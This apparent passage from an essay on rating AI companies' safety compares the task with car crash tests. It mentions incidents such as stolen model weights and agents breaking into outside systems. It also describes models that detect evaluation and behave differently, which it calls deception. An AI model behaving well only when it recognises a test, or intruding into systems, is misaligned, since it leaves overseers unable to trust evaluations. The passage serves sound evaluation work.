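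Crash raters can also compare their grades with road deaths. AI raters have no comparable record of catastrophes, but they could check whether companies with better grades have fewer incidents short of catastrophe, such as stolen model weights or agents breaking into outside systems. This comparison could mislead, because a company with good monitoring may notice, and so report, more incidents.

Unlike a car, an AI model may detect that someone is evaluating it and behave differently, which the EU Code's glossary counts as a form of deception. The Code requires evaluators to minimise this problem, but a rater can't assume they have succeeded. A good result might show only that the model behaves well when it recognises a test.

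The closest equivalent to a crash test is therefore an experiment on the model itself, under conditions realistic enough that the model can't easily identify it as a test. Once a company releases a model, raters can try to break its public safeguards without the company's help. They can't test a model that the company uses only internally, or check who could steal its weights, unless the company or a regulator gives them access.
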